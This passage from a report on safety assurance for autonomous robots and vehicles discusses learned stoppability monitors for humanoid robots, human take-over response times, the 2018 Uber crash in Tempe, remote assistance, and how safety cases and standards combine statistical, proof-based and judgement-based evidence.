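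They call the work a proof of concept, and it succeeds as one. But the monitor enforces a single rule, which a hardware cut-off could also enforce, so its logic was probably the part of the robot least likely to be wrong.

### Monitors that learn whether a humanoid can stop

No short formula shows whether a humanoid can still stop, because that depends on its posture, its speed, which foot is on the ground and what its arms might hit. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a Unitree G1, the same robot model that Ding and colleagues used, can still stop. Three members of Ding's team also worked on this study.

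The robot picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it elsewhere and puts it down. The researchers recorded this task and loaded moments from the recordings into a simulator. From each moment they triggered the same stop and noted whether the simulated robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. They trained the network on these results and on extra examples of the kinds of situation it had misjudged.

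| Test | Unsafe moments recognised | Safe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, normal conditions | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Simulation, floor with more grip | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Five new recordings of the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

Only the first two rows describe the same trained network. Even in the last row, the stops were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often the real robot would have fallen. The second row shows how a change in the surroundings can make a learned monitor less reliable. On a floor with more grip, an abrupt stop can tip the robot over its own feet. The network had not learnt to predict this, and the share of unsafe moments it missed rose from 11 to 25 per cent.

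Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 per cent of unsafe moments satisfies safety integrity level 2. That rate is within the level's limits per demand, but those limits apply to functions needed less than once a year. This monitor has to recognise danger in every work cycle, because the simulated stop failed from 35 per cent of the moments sampled at even intervals from 33 recordings of the real robot. The limit for level 2 is therefore one dangerous failure in a million hours. The 99 per cent figure also comes from simulation, and the monitor missed about one unsafe moment in 17 in the recordings of the real robot.

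The 35 per cent is a problem for runtime assurance itself. In simulation, the risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. A strict Simplex rule would keep the robot out of every state from which it cannot stop safely, which might prevent it from doing its job. If the monitor instead triggers the fallback only once a stop is unlikely to succeed, the fallback comes too late. Sun and colleagues suggest improving the stopping movement so that it works from more states.

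Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, give the G1 a second option. When a stop command arrives, the robot tries to stop upright only if two learned estimates have both favoured stopping for the last five control steps, or a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping and sinks to the ground.

In 16,161 simulated stops, an attempt to stay upright would have failed 797 times. The monitor wrongly approved 31 of those 797 attempts, or 3.9 per cent. It also rejected 1,491 attempts that would have succeeded, so the robot would fall in 2,288 stops with the monitor instead of 797 without it. Nearly all of the falls with the monitor would be damped, which may be better for the robot, but a person standing beside it might prefer fewer falls.

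The real G1 made 150 attempts, 30 from each of five movements. It apparently failed 28 times in the hardest movement and five times in the three easiest together. For the second-hardest movement, the paper's list of counts has one failure in 30 attempts, but its comparison with simulation gives a failure rate of 50 per cent. The researchers did not record the robot's posture, so they inferred falls from the two estimates. Any fall that the estimates missed would count as a success.

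Both monitors learnt from examples, and nobody has proved that they judge every state correctly. Ding and colleagues say that the approach of Sun's team gives "a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee". By the zero-failure bound, such a monitor must catch 3,000 independent unsafe states without a miss to show that it misses no more than one in 1,000. Five recordings contain thousands of moments, but neighbouring moments are almost identical, so the recordings may provide little more evidence than five independent trials.

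A simulator can supply 3,000 unsafe states quickly. This makes a learned monitor easier to test than a whole robot, but the result would apply only to the simulated floors and movements.

### Whether the robot stays within the model

A proof of the braking rule covers every speed and distance in its model, including combinations that no tester has tried. In exchange, the owner has to show that the real robot and its surroundings stay within the model. The warehouse proof requires 0.675 metres at 1.5 metres a second. Different errors in its assumptions would add to this distance as follows:

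| What the proof assumes | What happens | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes act after 0.2 s | They act after 0.5 s | 45 cm |
| The robot slows by 3 m/s every second | It slows by 2 on a wet floor | 19 cm |
| The speed reading is correct | The robot is 10 per cent faster than the reading | 11 cm |
| The distance reading is correct | The picker is 10 cm closer than the reading | 10 cm |
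| The picker stands still | She walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | 112 cm |
| The scanner detects the picker | It does not | No distance is enough |

An engineer could include most of these in the model, for example by assuming the slowest brakes and a walking picker. The robot would then be safe in more situations, but it would also stop more often and farther from people.

If the proof is correct, the monitor can fail on a demand only when an assumption is false. Its probability of failure on demand is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption is false. Suppose the delay is too long on one demand in 50,000, the brakes are too weak on one in 50,000, and the scanner misses the picker on three in 50,000. The monitor then fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, even if some of these problems occur together. But a common cause, such as a wet floor, can make these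 problems more likely in real demands than in tests.

The owner can test these assumptions one at a time, and the robot can check some of them while it works. It can time-stamp every scanner reading and brake if the latest one is too old. It can also measure its deceleration at each stop and send a maintenance alert when the brakes weaken.

These checks do not detect a picker whom the scanner has missed. The monitor receives a fresh reading that shows an empty aisle, calculates that h is large and lets the robot drive on, as the proof allows. Only trials with the scanner itself can provide evidence that this happens on no more than three demands in 50,000, and the zero-failure bound requires 50,000 such trials without a miss.

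## Whether a person can step in soon enough

A supervisor might see a picker whom the scanner has missed and press stop. To count her as another safety barrier, the owner needs evidence of how often she steps in when needed and whether she does so in time.

### From the first sign of danger to a stop

The intervention path has six steps. A danger arises. The person notices it or receives a signal, works out what is happening, decides what to do, and operates a control. The robot then responds. Response time covers all six steps, but most of the experiments below measure only the time from the signal to the person's first action.

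The slowest step depends on the person's role:

| Role | How the person learns of the danger | What the person does | Likely source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator beside the robot | Sees or hears it move wrongly | Presses an emergency stop | Realising that the movement is wrong |
| Safety driver in a test car | Watches the road or hears an alarm | Brakes or steers | Looking up and making sense of the traffic |
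| Remote assistant | Usually receives a call from the robot | Sends an answer or a command | Waiting for the call to get through, then getting to know the scene |

Suppose a technician is teaching an industrial arm a new movement from one metre away, and the arm swings towards him at 2 metres a second. It reaches him in half a second. People took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign in one of the fastest results cited in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). The technician's task is harder because the arm moves all day, a wrong movement can look like a right one at first, and he also has to reach the button.

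An emergency stop therefore can't protect him from that swing, although it could free him sooner if the arm pinned him. If the arm moved at a quarter of a metre a second, he would have about four seconds, which would give him a fair chance. Many teaching controls also have a switch that the technician must hold half-pressed for the arm to move. If he lets go or clenches his hand in fright, the arm stops without his having to reach for anything.

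### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in all, in which drivers took back control of a car that had been driving itself. The researchers in each study measured the take-over time, which is how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a dangerous event.

The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds across 520 results, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each result is the mean or median for a group of people, although later papers sometimes describe them as 520 individual take-overs, so individual drivers varied more widely. The 19.79-second result comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

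Many of the studies compared two conditions, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences:

| Change | Effect on the average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
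| A warning by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, so take-over time depends partly on when people choose to act, not only on how fast they can. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was no hurry. An engineer who used the slower figure for an emergency would overestimate how long drivers take, and using the faster figure for a gentle reminder would underestimate it.

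The effect of practice is more worrying. A driver whose car rarely needs help will probably face the first real emergency without having practiced recently, while people in an experiment may have taken over several times within an hour.

Nearly all these experiments took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles, including one by Favarò and colleagues on 1,143 take-overs in real cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds. People may react faster in real cars than in simulators, but these were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a car owner watching a film would take over.

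### Why the average is the wrong figure

A safety barrier fails when the response is too late, so the evidence has to describe the slowest responses. Liang and colleagues report that the distribution of take-over times typically has a long tail of slow responses. As a consequence, "collisions are outliers", as Martens and Zhang (2020) write in their slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*.

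A log-normal distribution has this shape. The logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, so very slow responses are much more common than a bell curve of the times themselves would predict. In an invented example, half of the responses take less than 2.5 seconds, and the spread, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, is 0.5. To find the share of responses slower than a limit of t seconds, calculate

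z = ln(t / 2.5) / 0.5

and look up how much of a standard bell curve lies beyond z. For a limit of 5 seconds, z is 1.39, and 8 per cent lies beyond it.

| Time limit | Responses that are too late |
|---|---|
| 2.8 s, the average | 40 per cent |
| 5 s | 8 per cent |
| 8 s | 1 per cent |
| 11.7 s | 1 in 1,000 |
| 16 s | 1 in 10,000 |

If a car gave its driver the average time, four drivers in ten would have too little. For only one in 10,000 to be late, the car would have to give almost six times the average, or 16 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers about 445 metres in that time, so its software would have to detect the problem that far ahead.

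The spread in the example is invented but realistic. Its standard deviation is 53 per cent of the average, and in the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the standard deviation ranges from about a quarter of the average to about 60 per cent.

Small changes in the distribution have large effects on the tail. If holding a phone raises the median time from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, the share of drivers who miss an 8-second limit rises from 1 to 5 per cent. If the spread is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the limit must rise from 16 to 23 seconds for only one driver in 10,000 to miss it. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times tended to have larger standard deviations (correlation 0.82).

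Tests on a few dozen people have not measured the far end of this curve. The figure of 16 seconds depends on response times staying log-normal far beyond most of the data, and someone who has fallen asleep may not fit that pattern. By the zero-failure bound, a tester would need 30,000 responses, none of them late, to show with 95 per cent confidence that at most one in 10,000 is late. A rig can test a scanner that many times in three weeks, at one test a minute, but a person tested that often would come to expect the emergency, so the results would not show how quickly an unprepared person responds.

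The warehouse supervisor has a much worse chance of stepping in soon enough. If a picker steps out 1.5 seconds before a collision and the brakes need 0.9 seconds, the supervisor has 0.6 seconds to act. With the invented distribution, she would be in time about twice in a thousand attempts, assuming she was already watching.

### The time after the driver takes control

After touching the brake, a driver still has to avoid the hazard. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, call the time left at that point the takeover buffer. They tested 57 people in a simulator. The simulated car drove itself at 100 kilometres an hour until it warned of a crash blocking the lane seven seconds ahead, and the person then had to change lanes to get past. Each person did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre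 and an easy, medium or hard memory task beforehand.

More traffic made participants brake harder, steer more sharply and come closer to a collision. They also felt they had less time. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, but it did not significantly change how much time they thought they needed. Asking drivers whether they feel ready is therefore a poor way to set the limit.

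Liang and colleagues found that buffers of about five to six seconds were best for safety and comfort. Adding 5.5 seconds to the average take-over time from the meta-analysis gives about 8.2 seconds, which is more than the seven seconds that many experiments allow. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds. If five of those are reserved for the manoeuvre, five remain for taking over, and 8 per cent of drivers in the invented example would need longer. That would not necessarily cause a crash, since Liang and colleagues cite another experiment in which drivers completed every take-over with buffers of three to six seconds.

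The estimate of five to six seconds also has a weakness. Everyone had seven seconds in total, so only drivers who reacted quickly had a long buffer, and those drivers may also be better at changing lanes. To separate the effect of the buffer from that of skill, the researchers would have to vary the total time.

The participants had ten minutes of practice, and each warning came 30 to 60 seconds after the car started driving itself. The experiment can show how people cope with a take-over they expect, but not with one that comes after three uneventful hours of automated driving.

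### Why a more reliable machine is harder to supervise

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the test car and its safety driver as one system. Its failures include those that the car causes and the driver fails to correct:

rate of uncorrected failures = car's failure rate × chance that the driver fails to deal with a failure

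This is the formula for a safety barrier, with the driver as the barrier. But a driver's chance of failing depends on how well the navigation software works, which isn't normally true of a scanner. Drivers watch closely when the car swerves every few minutes, but they are likely to look at something else once it has driven perfectly for weeks.

These invented figures show what can follow:

| Machine fails dangerously | Person fails to correct it | Uncorrected failure |
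|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 1 in 1,000 times | Once in 10,000 hours |
| Once in 100 hours | 1 in 50 | Once in 5,000 hours |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 2 | Once in 2,000 hours |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 9 in 10 | Once in 110,000 hours |

The machine and its human supervisor together become five times more dangerous between the first row and the third, even though the machine itself becomes a hundred times more reliable. Only the last row has a machine so reliable that it hardly matters whether anyone is watching.

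Research on people who monitor automatic systems supports the direction of this effect. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and cites findings from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People check a system too little because it rarely fails, a problem psychologists call automation complacency. They detect failures less well when failures are rare, although complacency is lower in simple tasks.

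This evidence doesn't show how much complacency would reduce a supervisor's chance of stepping in with a particular robot. Complacency could halve that chance or reduce it to almost nothing. Koopman and Osyk therefore say a safety case should show that the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that she deals with failures properly, and that the machine's failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise. An owner who tested a supervisor with an early, unreliable version of the robot would have to test her again when the robot improved.

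### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and its only occupant was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator:

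| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down to where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Places her fully in the car's path and starts a one-second pause | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
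| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's plan relied on several timing assumptions, including that the software would recognise an obstacle in the car's path soon after detecting it. Recognition took 4.4 seconds. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking steadily across the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a pedestrian crossing, although Uber trained its operators for this.

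Uber also assumed the car could wait one second before braking hard. It had added the pause because the system sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and braking hard for no reason can cause a crash. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. But only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the pause began, so it left just 0.2 seconds.

Uber also assumed that the operator would notice an emergency without help, so no alarm sounded when the pause began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less than a third of the shortest group average in the meta-analysis, so the alarm could not have helped even an excellent driver.

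The pause would have been less harmful if strong braking had followed. Uber's software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared. If braking at that limit could not prevent a collision, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At its speed, and with the grip that police measured on that road, it needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking. Full braking at once could therefore have stopped the car or reduced the impact to a low speed. But the software also limited how fast braking could build up, so if only the pause had been removed, the car would by rough calculation still have hit Herzberg at 30 miles an hour or more.

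Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the collision in 17 versions and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test with a dummy, the car also stopped in time or slowed greatly.

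Uber had turned off the car's factory emergency braking and restricted its own system's braking, so it relied on the operator in emergencies the software couldn't handle. It assumed she would be watching the road, but her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

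The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. In the invented distribution of response times, a third of responses come within two seconds and 83 per cent within four. An operator watching the road with her hands over the wheel should respond faster than that, but even an attentive operator would have been an uncertain barrier.

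The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to btw.media (2026). The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and operator oversight, and for a lack of measures against complacency. She had completed that route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Koopman and Osyk's argument implies that a supervisor's attention will lapse in this situation. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one about five months before the crash.

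### Keeping a supervisor ready

Monitoring operators' attention is the most direct remedy. Uber's cars already had cameras facing the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators using phones and dismissed nine. They usually checked only after someone had reported a problem, so more operators probably used phones than were caught.

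After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a manager. If such a chime had sounded after three seconds in Tempe, the operator would have had three seconds left. Seven of her glances away in the last three minutes lasted at least that long, so the chime would also have sounded earlier. The NTSB says these changes begin to address the problem, but it reports no measurement of their effect. A camera also cannot show whether someone who is looking at the road has understood what is on it.

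In studies that compared drivers with and without a take-over warning, those with one reacted 0.58 seconds sooner on average, and sound or vibration worked much better than a visual signal alone. But a warning depends on the machine, or a separate system, detecting the danger. In the Uber crash, Uber's software detected it far too late, and Volvo's warning would have come 2.3 seconds earlier than Uber's. Drivers may also ignore warnings that come too often or too early, because they take them for false alarms.

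An owner could also plant test events. The warehouse software might show a simulated picker in danger on the supervisor's screen ten times a shift and record how fast she presses stop, without stopping the real robot. The robot would then seem to her to fail often, even if real failures were rare. The planted events would also measure her reliability under her normal working conditions. After 30 shifts without a late response, the owner would have 300 results and could put the upper limit on her chance of responding late at about 1 in 100, if the responses were independent.

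The evidence for planted events is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that people were one second faster the second time they took over, which suggests that practice helps. In the few studies where people could anticipate the warning, they were about half a second faster. These results come from short experiments, so they do not show that planted events keep people alert through months of work. The planted pickers must also look like real ones, or the supervisor will learn to recognise the test instead of the danger.

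Shorter shifts have the weakest support from the Tempe crash. Before it, Uber allowed ten hours of driving a day, with a break after at most 4.5 hours. Afterwards it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. Shorter shifts may well help against fatigue, but a four-hour limit would not have changed anything in Tempe, where the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no sign that she was tired.

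Uber also went back to two people per car, so the person in the driver's seat has fewer tasks and is watched by someone else. The two aren't independent barriers, though, because they may talk to each other or both trust the machine. Uber also turned Volvo's automatic braking back on, removed the one-second pause and cut the top speed in tests from 45 to 25 miles an hour. These were probably the best changes, because they made safety depend less on the operator. A car at 25 miles an hour takes four seconds to cover the distance it would cover in 2.2 seconds at 45, and its braking distance is less than a third as long.

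The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments. According to btw.media, that recommendation was still open in July 2026.

### What a network adds to the delay

A remote supervisor sees events after a delay. Suppose the camera image takes 0.3 seconds to reach a warehouse supervisor's screen, and her command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot's brakes. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot travels 45 centimetres before she sees what has happened and another 30 while her command travels to the brakes. A car at 30 miles an hour would travel almost seven metres in the same half-second.

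When a remote operator is steering, delay lets the robot travel farther before she can respond and also makes her corrections less accurate. She responds to the error on her screen, but the robot has moved by the time her command arrives, so the error has changed. If she keeps correcting before she sees the effect of her last command, she may steer too far. She can avoid this by driving slowly or pausing between commands, but both take time, so she would struggle to control a machine that must react quickly, even with a good picture.

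The average delay is again misleading, because a link that is almost always fast may still freeze occasionally. Suppose the warehouse link freezes for two seconds when the robot passes behind steel racks. Those racks also hide pickers from the scanner, so they both create the danger and delay human intervention. Measuring the delay in the open part of the hall would not reveal this common cause.

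A frozen image is especially dangerous because it may show an aisle as empty when it no longer is. A time stamp on every image lets the software detect the freeze. The robot can then slow down or stop by itself, as it does when a watchdog stops it because control messages don't arrive.

### When remote help counts as a safety barrier

*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists the conditions for remote help to work. The machine has to detect that it is in a situation it cannot handle, reduce the risk, and call for help over a reliable connection. A skilled person has to be free to answer, understand the scene, and either have the authority to act or be able to reach someone who does. Koopman adds that the machine must remain safe even if communication fails completely.

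Under these conditions, remote help can rarely serve as an emergency barrier. If the warehouse robot doesn't detect a kneeling picker, the missed detection both endangers the picker and prevents the robot from calling for help. A supervisor who watched every image continuously could avoid that problem, but she would have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened.

A remote supervisor counts as a barrier only if she gets a signal that doesn't depend on the fault she is guarding against, and has more time than almost all responses take, including network delay and any wait for an answer. The robot must also reach a safe state by itself if the connection fails. Suppose a sensor in the floor warns her that the robot has left its permitted area and is heading for an open loading dock 20 metres away. At 1.5 metres a second, she has a little over 12 seconds to respond, after allowing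 for braking and half a second of network delay. In the invented distribution, fewer than one response in 1,000 would be too late. But the same sensor could stop the robot directly, which would be faster and would not depend on her being available.

In most cases, then, the robot has to make itself safe by stopping automatically, and the remote assistant then helps it get going again. Her speed affects how long the robot blocks the aisle, but not whether it hits someone, so the owner should not count her as a barrier when calculating the harm rate.

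That division works only where the robot can safely stand still. The Waymo that stopped in a lane of US 101 was there for more than two minutes before the crash, and a remote assistant could in principle have used that time to move the car or call for help. When a stop is safe for only a few minutes, the safety claim has to include how long remote assistants take to answer a call.

Staffing then matters as much as reaction time. If one assistant looks after 20 robots, and each calls once every two hours and needs three minutes of help, she is busy half the time. A robot that calls at a random moment therefore has about an even chance of having to wait. If a power cut stops all 20 at once, the last waits 57 minutes. Koopman asks how operators would handle such mass disruptions, which can't be judged from the average wait on ordinary days.

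Remote assistants can also create danger, as one did in Austin by giving a Waymo a wrong answer about a school bus. Koopman remarks that the car's computer apparently doesn't reject bad advice about school buses, though defenders of remote assistance commonly say it would. If a fleet's assistants give 1,000 answers a day and one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, these errors place an extra demand on the fleet's other safety barriers about every ten days.

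## How a safety case joins the evidence and keeps it valid

To show that the warehouse robot meets its target, the owner has to connect the test results, the proof of the braking rule and the records of response times in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that a safety case has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, which distinguishes it from a collection of useful information or a checklist of good practice. Readers of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

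### A safety case for the warehouse robot

The top claim is that a robot working among trained adults in this warehouse, at up to 1.5 metres a second, seriously injures someone at most once in ten million hours. Six claims support it. The last column of the table gives each claim's defeater, which is a reason the claim might be false or the evidence insufficient.

| Claim | Evidence | Rests on | Defeater |
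|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot endangers someone at most once in 1,000 hours | 100 demands in 120,000 hours of overhead camera footage | Statistics | Pickers take more risks once they trust the robot |
| The scanner misses the person on at most 3 demands in 50,000 | 50,000 staged trials without a miss | Statistics | No dummy in the trials was kneeling |
| If the scanner detects the person in time, and the delay and brakes stay within their limits, the robot stops in time | The braking rule | Proof | The picker is running |
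| The delay or the brakes exceed their limits on at most 2 demands in 50,000 | 75,000 measured stops, none of them late | Statistics | The floor is more slippery than in the tests |
| Nothing that creates a demand also disables the scanner or the brakes | A list of shared parts and conditions, and tests in fog | Judgement | A shared cause that nobody listed |
| The supervisor cannot override the scanner's stop | A check of every possible run of the override program | Proof | The program on the robot differs from the one checked |

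Missed pickers and late stops together account for at most 5 failures in 50,000 demands, or one in 10,000. Multiplying that by one demand per 1,000 hours gives exactly the target. The supervisor gets no credit in this calculation because she would rarely be quick enough. The only claim about her is that she cannot make things worse.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, write that industrial safety cases normally combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest, and that complete statistics for a whole system are usually neither available nor required. But the claim that rests on judgement matters as much as the others, because a shared cause that nobody listed could multiply the harm rate, whatever the 50,000 trials showed.

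Defeaters can also expose evidence that is too weak for its claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) includes the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. By the zero-failure bound, a drone with 100 good flights could still have a problem on as many as one flight in 34.

The owner can test the scanner and brakes with dummies, but can count real demands only once robots are driving among the pickers. Until then, the claim about demands relies on a rate estimated by judgement.

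### Doubt about the argument itself

An assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each of the six claims may be only 70 per cent sure that all of them are true, because the six 5 per cent doubts can add up. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong an assessment can be. They include this possibility in the risk:

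risk ≤ p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

Here p_L is the assessor's confidence that the safety case is right, q_L is the failure rate it claims, and q_H is the highest plausible rate if the case is wrong.

Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure of the warehouse case. If it is wrong, the scanner might miss one person in ten, which at one demand per 1,000 hours means an injury every 10,000 hours. The bound is then

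0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is a hundred times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the assessor's doubt about the argument. Lowering the claimed rate to one injury in a billion hours would make almost no difference unless that doubt also decreased.

A backup claim helps more. Strigini (2025) notes in workshop slides that safety analyses often contain unused material that could support a weaker claim if the main one failed. For example, the owner might argue that even with a poor scanner, the robot's bumper would keep injuries to one per million hours. If the assessor is 90 per cent sure of that as well, the bound falls from a hundred times the target to about twelve times.

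### What the standards require, and what they leave open

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, go through its clauses on safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means a particular claim in the safety case is false. The manufacturer must collect these measurements throughout the product's life and consider revising the indicators when it updates the software. Accident counts alone do not meet the standard, because some indicators must give warning before anyone is hurt. The assessor must still judge whether the chosen indicators cover enough of the case.

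ISO 21448 covers dangers that road vehicles pose even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that cannot recognise people in low sun. According to Salako and Muhammad, it calls for design, verification and validation measures, and for further work once the vehicles are in use. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts this standard and ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard on faults, to components that use artificial intelligence, and gives guidance on building convincing claims about them. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 was written for warehouse robots, but an owner could use their methods.

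*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar where engineers and researchers discussed these standards. It notes that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how safe is safe enough, so someone has to decide how much risk may remain.

ISO 10218 requires stopping measurements for industrial robots, so part of the evidence for a protective stop has to come from tests. But a few measurements cannot establish how often a stop will be late, and the assessor still has to judge how many are enough.

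On these accounts, evidence about barriers supplements testing. A good barrier can reduce how much testing the whole robot needs, but someone still has to test the barrier and check that it suits the robot. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) likewise treats simple, separately verified safety subsystems as only part of the solution for driverless cars.

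A barrier's reliability depends on the machine it protects. Suppose new navigation software prevents nine out of ten demands on the scanner, but the remaining tenth includes all the kneeling pickers that the scanner misses. The scanner now fails on a share of demands ten times as large, so the harm rate has not changed. An owner who multiplied the new demand rate by the old probability of failure would claim a tenfold improvement that had not happened.

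Regulators outside robotics differ on whether good engineering practice can replace statistical evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that Western aviation authorities accept good practice for design faults without a statistical demonstration. The British nuclear regulator wants both excellent production and independent checks, which include statistical testing. The nuclear approach is better for the warehouse, whose safety functions are simple enough to test thousands of times.

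### Who has to check the evidence in Europe

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an outside body to assess six categories of machinery, according to the European Parliament's summary. Two of these categories cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether they are separate components or built into a machine.

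An ordinary laser scanner with fixed rules would not fall into these two categories, but a camera system trained to recognise pickers, which stops the robot when it detects one, might. The camera's classification depends largely on whether software that was trained during development but no longer changes counts as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, thinks most machine-learning components will probably count, though this is one company's interpretation and would bring certifiers more work.

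The list determines who must assess the machine, not how many trials are enough. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk, so an owner who replaces the scanner after the sale may take on duties that previously belonged to the manufacturer.

### Checking the assumptions while the robots work

Some assumptions in a safety case are true at first and become false later, and others will be wrong from the start. UL, the company behind UL 4600, has found that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, although about 18 per cent of American pedestrian deaths happen on freeways and highways.

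*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes a gradual version of this called practical drift. In its example, an aircraft uses a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. To get aircraft off the runway faster, an operator might let the network stay in control for longer before a backup takes over. If nothing bad happens, nobody regards the change as a violation, and the operator relaxes something else. Each safe day seems to confirm that the aircraft is as safe as before, even though the safety margin is shrinking. In the warehouse, a shift manager could do the same by making the scanner's zone a little smaller to avoid unnecessary stops.

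Injuries would reveal the problem far too late. A hundred robots that met the target exactly would seriously injure one person in about eleven years. Even at ten times that rate, the owner would wait more than a year for the first injury, on average. The owner therefore has to measure the claims lower down in the argument, with limits set in advance:

| What the owner logs for 100 robots | Limit | Response |
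|---|---|---|
| Demands, from the overhead cameras | More than 100 in a month | Reduce speed and find the cause |
| Late stops, including stops for false alarms | 5 in a week | Halt the fleet |
| Near misses in which the scanner did not react to a person in danger | 1 | Halt the fleet |
| Override times, from a stop until the supervisor restarts the robot | More than 1 restart in 100 within two seconds | Suspend remote restarts |

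The limits follow from the claims in the safety case. At one demand per 1,000 hours, the fleet would have about 73 demands a month, and the number would exceed 100 by chance in fewer than one month in 500. At the scanner's claimed failure rate, the whole fleet would miss about one person in 19 years, so the chance of a miss in the first year would be only 5 per cent. A supervisor who restarts a robot within two seconds has probably not checked the aisle.

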